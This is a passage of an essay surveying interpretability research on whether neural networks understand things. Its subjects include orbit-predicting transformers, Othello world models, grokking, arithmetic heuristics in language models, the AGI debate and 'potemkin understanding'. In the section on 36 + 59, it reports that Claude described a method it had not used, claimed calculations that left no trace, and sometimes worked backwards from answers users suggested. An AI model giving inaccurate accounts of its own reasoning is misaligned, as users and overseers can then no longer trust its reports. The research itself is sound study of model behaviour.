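In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Astronomers could then predict the planets' positions very accurately, but Kepler's ellipses did not explain why orbits have this shape. Isaac Newton later explained it with a law of gravity:

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

*F* is the force between the planet and the sun, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. The same law applies to tides and falling apples.

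Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits would learn anything like Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, like a word in a text. Then they trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions.

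It did so almost perfectly, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. Its *R*² was above 0.9999, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

Next they trained the network a little further, which is called fine-tuning, to output the gravitational force on each planet. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces as examples, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems. To find out what law its answers followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including these three:

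- *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))
- *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)
- *F* ∝ cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂))

(∝ means "is proportional to".) Three of the five formulas leave out distance, so under them, doubling a planet's distance from the sun would not change the pull on it. Vafa and colleagues also trained a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law for every sample.

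These formulas are probably not laws that the network uses. Symbolic regression will return some formula for almost any set of numbers, and a bizarre one mainly shows that nothing simple fits. The network was also at a disadvantage because it saw only the planets' paths, while the comparison model received their masses directly. The network would have had trouble working out the masses, since a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move, so its path hardly depends on its own mass. This does not so easily explain the poor force predictions in our own solar system, where each planet's mass stays the same and the network could in principle have learned it from a few examples.

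### The inductive-bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test. Any set of examples fits many rules, as 2, 4, 6, 8 did in the discussion of AIXI. The rules that a learner tends to pick are its *inductive bias*. A network that has learned a world model should pick rules that fit that model when it learns something new from a few examples.

The simplest version uses a marker that moves along a line of five positions. It starts at position 1, and each move is "left", "right" or "stay". The sequences "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3. The test then goes as follows:

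1. Train a network to predict the next legal move.
2. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune the network on a few move sequences together with the label of the position where each one ends.
4. Ask it for the labels of other sequences.
5. Repeat with new random labels, starting each time from the same trained network.

A network that keeps track of the position should give "right, right" and "right, stay, right" the same label every time. Write *m*(*x*) for the label that the network gives to sequence *x*. The two measures are

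*R* = probability that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*y*) when *x* and *y* end in the same position

*D* = probability that *m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*y*) when they end in different positions

Both *R* and *D* are necessary, because a network that always answered 0 would have a perfect *R* and a *D* of zero. Even a perfect tracker would give two positions the same random label half the time, so the published scores use a scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On the five-position line, the transformer's top-ranked next move was always legal, but the model scored only 0.48 for *R* and 0.68 for *D*.

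For the orbits, the state is a list of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets in which the correct output was a simple function of that state. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones. They conclude that it had learned a patchwork of heuristics.

### Kepler or Newton

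In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of this failure to how the network was set up. When bins are treated as tokens, nothing in the input shows that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. The network has to learn this in training, and it had learned it only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read coordinates off the network's internal codes for the bins, they got an *R*² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a set of fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map of space would struggle to work out distances, let alone forces. They admit that the network might have stored a better map in a form that their method could not read.

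They then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves. At first, small errors built up and sent the predicted planets into the sun or off to infinity, but adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. Predictions became more accurate than with tokens, but the network still did not represent forces precisely. When it could use the last 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.998, and the force with only about 0.9. It was apparently predicting as Kepler would have, by fitting an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continuing the curve.

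When Liu and colleagues let the network use only the last two positions, the result reversed. It now encoded the force with an *R*² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The reason is easy to see from Newton's laws. Over a short time step *t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × *t*²

With no force acting on it, the planet would repeat its last movement. The final term adds the effect of gravity. Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse by its shape alone, so the network has to find the acceleration.

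Liu and colleagues used an easier setting than the original study, with one planet at a time and a sun that always had the same mass. Finding a quantity in a network's activity also doesn't prove that the network uses it. But their result shows that a transformer can learn something close to Newton's law from orbits, and that Vafa and colleagues found a fault in one network and its training, not a limit on all such networks.

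It also shows that the most accurate network may not have the deepest understanding of its subject. The networks with longer memories made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing on accuracy alone would therefore pick the network that fits ellipses. But if a collision knocked a planet into a new orbit, a network that works from forces would need only two new positions to carry on, while one that fits a single ellipse to the whole history would mix the old orbit with the new. The ellipse is still a real and very compact regularity, so this network would have a good deal of understanding on the compression account, though less on the causal account.

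### The board inside an Othello network

The evidence from Othello is more encouraging. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A player therefore has to know the colour of the discs on the board to tell which moves are legal.

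In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves, with no information about the rules or the existence of a board. It learned to predict legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network to work out the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity, and it was usually right. When they altered that activity to change a disc's colour, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which shows that the first network was using its record of the board to make predictions.

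Nanda and colleagues found a simpler form of the record in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network mainly represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This makes sense because the same rule for legal moves then works for both players. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello moves all learned the layout of the board.

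Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to Othello, assigning random labels to whole boards. The transformer they had trained on Othello scored 0.70 for *R* and 0.62 for *D*. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not made the network more likely to rely on the board in a new task. Four other network designs improved on *R* after learning the game, but all four got worse on *D*.

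When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained wrong discs, but the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as on the right one. The likely explanation is that the networks had kept enough of the board to work out the legal moves, which was all their training rewarded, and tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike.

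These findings are compatible. A network can build a partial model of the board and use it for the task it trained on, but not for another task. People do this too, but a more complete understanding of the board would make it easy to say which player has more discs. The networks that did better on the probe also learned to answer that question better. The probe is less convincing on boards that differ only slightly, since a sensible learner might give them the same label and so do worse when the labels are random.

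A harsher test would search deliberately for failures, as the Go researchers did. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an opponent that always picks the legal move most likely to make a network reply with an illegal one. This could expose gaps in the network's model of the board that never show up in ordinary games.

### Human illusions and invisible features

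People also make strange mistakes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. They still look unequal after you measure them, but nobody would say that you don't understand length. And no human Go player has faced an opponent who practised against a frozen copy of their brain. Such an opponent might well find weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

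But you can trust the ruler over your eyes, because your understanding of length doesn't depend on how the lines look. KataGo can partly check its network's evaluation of a position by looking ahead, but it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. People are also much easier to correct. A novice can learn to defend against the circular attack from a short explanation, and can then use the defence against rings of any size.

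Research on networks that label images offers a different defence of the machines. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. For instance, tiny changes to the pixels in a photograph of a dog may lead a network to label it "cat". Many researchers took such errors as a sign that the network had learned nothing sensible about dogs or cats.

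Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that such networks often pick up real patterns that people can't see. In one experiment, they altered images so that a network would misclassify them, then relabelled each image with the wrong answer. A dog that the network mistook for a cat, for example, was labelled a cat. They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The new network did well, even though every label in its training set would have looked wrong to a person. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that also help to identify real cats. When the researchers removed such patterns from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

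People may be able to see some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people guessed which labels a machine would give to adversarial images, and did better than chance on most of the images. But not every adversarial example depends on such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use real patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

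If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network that classifies the altered photograph of a dog as a cat has learned something true about photographs, but this falls short of understanding cats. Changing a faint pattern in the pixels does not change the animal, so a network that relies on the pattern has an incorrect model of what the answer depends on.

The circular attack doesn't fit fully into either group. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, and people have used the attack to beat several more, so it isn't a quirk of one set of weights. KataGo may well rely on features that predict life and death in nearly all normal games, but it misjudges whether a ring of stones has any liberties left. The rules of Go settle that, so the error doesn't depend on human judgment the way mislabeling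 a picture of a cat does.

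## How networks add numbers

Nobody has traced exactly how KataGo judges whether a ring of stones is alive. Addition is a simpler task, and researchers have traced it through some networks almost step by step. They work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal computations produce a neural network's output. For addition, they have found a good deal that is more than a lookup table but less than a grasp of the rule.

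### From memorised sums to a rule

Addition modulo 113 is like addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. If a total is 113 or more, you subtract 113, so 55 + 71 makes 13. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, so all the answers would fit in a small lookup table.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30% of these sums and tested it on the rest. Each number went in as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 14 comes after 13. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, because it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

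Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this delayed success in 2022 and called it "grokking". According to Queloz and Beckmann, a researcher had gone on holiday and left a network training.

The network kept changing after it reached a perfect training score because the training program penalised large weights as well as errors. It could still lower its total penalty by switching to a method that needed smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues found that the late improvement did not happen without a pressure of this kind. The compression reply to Block relied on the size of the universe to rule out a giant table. Here, a modest penalty on large weights was enough to make a network replace a table it could easily store.

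The improvement was also less sudden than it looked. Once the researchers knew what rule the network had found, they could test the network from any stage of training with the rule removed, or with only the rule kept. These tests showed that the network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the rule alongside them. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only in the last phase, when the penalty on weights cleared away the memorised sums. So for a time the network contained a general method that did not show in its test score.

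### Adding by turning

The rule treats each number as a turn around a circle. A full turn stands for 113, so a single step is 360° ÷ 113, or about 3.19°. To add 55 and 71:

1. 55 steps make a turn of 175.2°.
2. 71 steps make a turn of 226.2°.
3. Together they make 401.4°, which is one full turn and another 41.4°.
4. 41.4° is 13 steps, so the answer is 13.

Going round the circle takes care of subtracting 113.

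The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which give the horizontal and vertical position of a point on the circle. It combines two angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add and *w* is the size of one step. A matching formula gives the sine. The network then gives every possible answer *c* the score

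cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

In effect, the network turns back by *c* steps and measures how close that comes to the starting point. The cosine is 1 at the starting point and lower everywhere else. For *c* = 13, 55 + 71 − 13 = 113, which is a full turn, so the score is 1.

One circle is not precise enough, because the wrong answer 14 lands only 3.19° from the starting point and scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely therefore used five circles, on which each step was 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. On the last circle, 14 lands nearly opposite the starting point and scores −0.97, but 63 lands very close to it. No wrong answer scores high on all five circles. The table gives the scores of three possible answers to 55 + 71. It weights the circles equally, though the network weights them somewhat differently.

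| Size of one step | Score of 13 | Score of 14 | Score of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 3.19° | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 35 × 3.19° | 1.00 | −0.37 | −1.00 |
| 41 × 3.19° | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.63 |
| 42 × 3.19° | 1.00 | −0.69 | −0.86 |
| 52 × 3.19° | 1.00 | −0.97 | 1.00 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 0.11 |

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. When the researchers deleted the five circles from its computations, it did no better than chance. It did slightly better than before when they deleted everything that belonged to other step sizes. They also replaced its output with a weighted sum of the five cosines, and the error on test sums fell to about a fifth of what it had been.

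Other networks may solve the same problem differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn different methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) says that one network can contain several methods in parallel.

### The shortcuts in language models

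A language model has to learn addition along with everything else in its training text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models do simple arithmetic, such as 226 − 68. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, which has about eight billion weights.

The researchers tested which parts of the model mattered by recording one part's activity on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and pasting it into a run on 226 − 68. If the model's answer shifted from 158 towards 38, that part was important. In the middle and later layers, about 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough for the model to give correct answers.

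Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to whether the first number is even, for example. Suppose one unit raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, a second those of numbers that end in 8, and a third those of numbers from 155 to 165. Only 158 gets a higher score from all three, though no single unit computes the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they could sort 91% of the important units into recognisable types.

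They then switched off one type of unit at a time. On problems that that type's heuristic applied to, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell by less on other problems. It did not fall to zero, partly because several heuristics apply to each problem and the remaining ones still favoured the right answer. More heuristics applied to the problems the intact model got wrong than to the ones it got right, but together they raised the score of the correct answer by less.

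Copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved during training showed how the heuristics develop. The heuristics already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic in the earliest copy that was good at it, and they built up gradually from there. The researchers found no sign that another method came first or took over later, as the circles did in the small network. A plausible reason is that sums are a tiny part of what a language model learns, so it gains little from replacing shortcuts that mostly work.

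In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark reached a different conclusion. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add by a version of the method with circles. The two findings may be more similar than they look. If one turn of a coil covers ten numbers, the position around the coil gives the last digit, and a unit that favours results ending in 8 is using the same information. Whether that unit counts as a separate heuristic or as part of one algorithm depends partly on how researchers group the units. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for types of heuristic that people would recognise. They also argue that circular patterns are only part of how the models do arithmetic.

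### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a more unified method in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model that Nikankin and colleagues studied. The researchers asked the model questions like "what month is six months after August?" It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle of twelve and could have answered by moving six places round the circle.

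The addition happens in 28 units in one layer, and the model uses the same 28 for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The units fall into groups, and each group tracks the total on a circle of a different size, such as 2, 5 or 10. On the circle of 5, for example, 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19, and the other circles distinguish these numbers.

Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by moving activity between questions. When they pasted the activity for 6 + 8 into any question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they pasted the activity for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. These swaps gave the predicted answer much more often than chance, but far from every time.

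The model is worse at the final conversion. It fails on questions like "twenty months after October", but when the researchers pasted its activity from such questions into ordinary sums, it gave the correct total (here 30) 63% of the time. It had often added correctly but then failed to turn 30 into June. It also cannot reliably add modulo 7, 12 or 24 when asked directly.

This mixture of strengths would be strange in a person. Someone who understood why 14 becomes February would also see why 30 becomes June.

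### 36 + 59

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model in the company's Claude family, for 36 + 59 and traced how it reached 95.

The company's 2025 post, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes two parallel paths. One estimates the answer as somewhere near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate off by less than 5 picks out the right one, and the model never has to carry a digit. The second path relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, much like the clerk's table without the slip.

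The same part of the model was active in text with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, one observation began at 6 minutes past the hour and the earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes, so the model predicted that it would end at 45. The model had to work out that the situation called for addition, which neither the clerk nor a pocket calculator could do.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, and separately learned to do arithmetic by getting answers right.

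This makes explanation a weaker test of understanding in a language model than in a pupil. A pupil who describes carrying digits has usually just done it. The model's answer shows that it can describe long addition, which is a real ability, but it is weak evidence of which sums the model will get right.

The model sometimes describes its own reasoning more accurately when it writes the steps down before it answers. Anthropic found that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the steps matched its internal activity. But when it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, and the researchers could find no trace of one. If the user suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards from that answer to produce the steps. Anthropic cautions that its technique captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, so a missing trace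 does not prove that there was no calculation.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use findings like these to distinguish three tiers of understanding.

- *Conceptual understanding* means having one internal representation for the many ways in which a thing can appear. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked about the model's physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.
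- *State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting such representations into facts, for example that Michael Jordan played basketball. It can also include keeping track of changes, as the Othello network does when discs change colour.
- *Principled understanding* means having a compact procedure that replaces a large number of separate facts. The main example is the network that adds modulo 113.

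The third tier seems too easy to reach. A pocket calculator also has a compact procedure that yields any number of sums, and hardly anyone thinks it understands addition. The network learned its procedure instead of being given it, but that is a fact about its training. Beckmann and Queloz accept that the procedure does not change after training ends. They call the result "crystallized" understanding, in contrast to "fluid" understanding, which finds new principles for new kinds of problems.

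The trained network would need more training to add modulo 114, because its angles would all be slightly wrong. A person who knew why the angles worked would just divide the circle into 114 parts. The network has more understanding than a table of 12,769 sums, because it uses one method that also works on sums it has never seen. But it is more like the clerk, who could not switch to base eight, than the word "principled" suggests.

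### Many mechanisms of uneven quality

Language models raise a further difficulty, because they often use good and bad methods at the same time. Queloz and Beckmann think that users cannot avoid asking what a model understands. They call this understanding "polyphonic", meaning that it is spread over many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, with no central control.

They compare a model to a jury that sits for several days, with new jurors every morning. Each group reads the notes that earlier groups have left and adds its own. Some jurors are experts, and others judge witnesses by their manner. There is no foreman, and nobody follows the whole case, but on the last day the jury has to give one verdict. Each group of jurors represents a layer of the network, and the notes represent the shared list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

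A network sometimes needs several mechanisms together, as with the two paths for 36 + 59, but in other cases different mechanisms can each do the whole task alone. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study that searched GPT-2, an early language model, twenty times for a small set of connections that could carry out a given task. It found several sets with little overlap, and no single connection was indispensable.

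They therefore warn that finding a crude shortcut in a model does not show that the model lacks understanding, because the shortcut may be part of a reliable combination. They also warn that when a good mechanism that researchers have identified stays inactive, another good one may be at work.

A model can also contain a good mechanism that doesn't reliably determine its output. Some language models have one that correctly distinguishes logically valid arguments from invalid ones on any topic. But other mechanisms respond to how believable the statements are and can outweigh the first, so the model is more likely to reject a valid argument if its premises are absurd. Queloz and Beckmann therefore separate the *depth* of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general its mechanisms are, from its *hold*, which is how reliably those mechanisms control the output. On "twenty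 months after October", Llama's addition is often sound but has a poor hold on the answer.

This distinction is useful, but it could make claims of understanding too hard to refute. If a good mechanism could always be present but outweighed when a model answers wrongly, no number of wrong answers would count decisively against the model. Queloz and Beckmann reply that researchers can look inside the model and check for the mechanism. That works for small models and short sums, but nobody can yet search a large model completely. Queloz and Beckmann also credit a model with understanding in a given case only if the good mechanism controls the output, so hidden ability alone is no reason to trust the model.

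Their first warning also needs qualifying. The combination that Claude uses for 36 + 59 gives exact answers as long as its estimate is off by less than 5, which is easy enough for two-digit numbers. For ten-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be correct to about nine digits, and the model would need some other way to determine the digits in between. The school method works for numbers of any length, so it would help more with longer sums even if both methods are perfect on two-digit ones.

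All the models in these studies are small beside today's leading ones. Queloz and Beckmann think the evidence suggests that larger models rely less on shortcuts, even though they have more room to memorise. They cite research suggesting that larger networks are more likely to settle on simple solutions and have spare capacity for rare tasks that small networks have to neglect. They acknowledge that a model better able to form general methods may still not form or use them.

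### Are human minds any different?

One objection is that human minds are divided too. Psychologists have long described people as using quick shortcuts alongside slower reasoning, and the brain does many things at once. If this doesn't stop people from understanding addition, it is hard to see why it should stop a machine.

Beckmann and Queloz answered in 2025 that people can notice and override their shortcuts, and that people look for a few principles to explain many facts. In 2026 they put more weight on practice, arguing that people often have only fragments of understanding but can pull them together. For example, someone who half remembers Kepler's laws and has to explain them to a child will try things out on paper and revise until the pieces fit. A person who can explain something can therefore usually also do it and spot mistakes in it, so it is reasonable to infer one of these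 abilities from another. Language models do not yet coordinate their abilities as reliably.

This is a better answer than saying that the human mind is unified, but it may overrate people. Skemp's boy would have misled any teacher who judged his division by his multiplication. The difference between people and language models seems to be one of degree.

Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 experiment that compared a model trained to reason at length with the simpler model it came from. The simpler model could already make the individual moves, such as planning, checking and going back to an earlier step, but it did not make them at the right times. The researchers closed most of the gap between the two models by adding a small program that chose the next move.

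## Whether language models understand what they can do

The networks that researchers have traced most closely are small, and some of them can only add. The leading language models of late 2026 are the first machines broad enough to be candidates for a dumb general intelligence. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model leads in operating computers, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. It scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games that people can work out without instructions.

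These are facts about competence. People who accept all of them still disagree about how much the models understand.

### Broad and shallow, or already general

In *AGI versus "broad, shallow intelligence"* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models were broad because they could attempt many kinds of problem, and shallow because their answers sounded right but were rarely trustworthy. One of his examples was the puzzle of getting people and goods across a river in a small boat. Marcus wanted a system to reason about boats, rivers and people, but he thought the models relied on the wording of similar puzzles online and so gave ridiculous answers to some altered versions.

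Marcus's term is close to "dumb general intelligence", though he did not think the models were general yet. He quoted a practical test from François Chollet, who said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when it is no longer easy to find problems that ordinary people can solve without training but AI models cannot. Such problems were easy to find in 2025. Chollet's foundation built ARC-AGI-3 from such problems, so a nearly perfect score suggests that they have become much harder to find. Marcus's phrase "masters of none" also fits the models less well now.

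But Marcus claimed both that the models were unreliable and that they did not understand what their words meant. Better results have weakened the first claim. They count against the second only if such results require comprehension, which is the point in dispute.

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to computer science, argued in *Nature* that general intelligence was already here. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, explains that they require breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. Depth in this sense is about results, and a pocket calculator has it in arithmetic, so a system could have plenty of depth and comprehend very little.

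Chen and his colleagues ranked the evidence in three tiers. The lowest requires only adequate conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold medals in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They thought the best models had reached the expert tier, and pointed out that hardly any humans reach the superhuman one.

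Their main argument is that it would be unfair to demand more evidence of understanding from a machine than from a person. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that when we assess other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". We judge them by conversation and problem-solving. They answer several objections similarly. If someone says the models lack a world model, they reply that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. If someone says the models need far more examples than a child does, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year.

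The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in a comment on the Daily Nous page that a large enough lookup table would pass any test of this kind. He also defended treating people and machines differently. A glance is normally enough to tell that the fruit in a shop grew on a tree, he argued, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing fakes. He said we can infer that other people produce good answers much as we would because we know they have brains like ours, but we have no similar knowledge about computers.

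Maudlin is right that background knowledge matters here and that using it is not a bias. But he also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show.

Other critics focused on the definition. Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Daniel Story found it odd that they define it by reference to humans but call it an anthropocentric bias to require control of a body. Will Conner thought a general intelligence might have to form new goals in response to new situations, which language models do not do without a prompt. Chen and his colleagues reply in their article that an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent. Lin also separates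 competence at tasks from agency, and doing so makes the question of comprehension easier to handle. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the article for shifting from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and objects even more to the question itself.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, accuses Chen and his colleagues of circular reasoning. He argues that engineers build language models to produce text that looks as if a thinking person wrote it, so the resemblance cannot be evidence of thought. Salvaggio would say that a model that passes the bar exam behaves *as if* it knows the law. He worries that words such as "know" lead people to trust a machine's judgement where it has none.

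The circularity is real for conversation, because developers train models on people's opinions about which answer is better, and the judge in a Turing test relies on much the same thing. The objection is weaker for results that nobody can get just by sounding right. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. Some of his other examples are about experience, such as a model writing about police brutality without ever having felt a baton, or consoling a lonely person without being present. These are good reasons to deny that a model has a human's experience, but they don't settle whether it has functional understanding. Saying that a model only behaves "as if" it understands the law tells us something about its functional understanding only if we can name a case that it would get wrong and a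 person who knew the law would get right.

### Good definitions and bad examples

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a language model may misunderstand things in ways no person would, and that exam writers had no reason to test for.

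They put this formally. Take every string of text that bears on a concept, such as every possible poem. An interpretation *f* of the concept gives each string *x* the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it does not. Let *g* be the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions *S* such that, for every interpretation *f* that a person might have,

if *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *g*

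So a person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have the right concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers them correctly but gets other questions about the concept wrong. The name refers to the fake villages that the minister Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

The researchers used definitions as keystones, because we usually trust a person who can define a haiku to recognise one. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, they gave it three kinds of task:

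- *Classify.* Decide whether an example fits the concept, for instance whether two words form a slant rhyme.
- *Generate.* Produce an example that meets certain conditions, such as a game with a given number of players in which particular players have a strictly dominant strategy.
- *Edit.* Change an example so that it does or doesn't fit, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

In one test, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When the researchers asked it to complete a poem in that scheme whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly answered that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme.

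| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Random guessing would get half of the classification questions wrong. The published classification error rates are twice those in the table, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled them so that 1 means no better than chance.

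Mancoridis and colleagues also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. They conclude that the models fail partly because they have conflicting notions of the same concept. This fits GPT-4o but fits the other models less well. Claude was among the least consistent models but made the fewest mistakes in generating and editing. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, contradicted itself only 2% of the time but still got more than half of the editing tasks wrong, so some models may have had a stable but mistaken idea of a concept, much as people do.

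A more general test needed no human markers. Each model answered a question from a standard exam, wrote related questions of its own, answered those, and then graded its answers. One model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but did not accept this answer when grading. The models' grades differed from the expected ones in 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this figure as a minimum, since a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But some of these errors could be slips in working out a particular case, and people who understand what a cousin is make such slips too.

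The study's most important gap is its lack of human scores. Students often recite a definition and then misapply it, and even experts find it hard to decide whether an internet forum post shows a particular bias. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of errors that nobody who understood the concept would make. They also tried a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. These are reasonable answers, but without human scores we can't tell how many of the errors only machines make.

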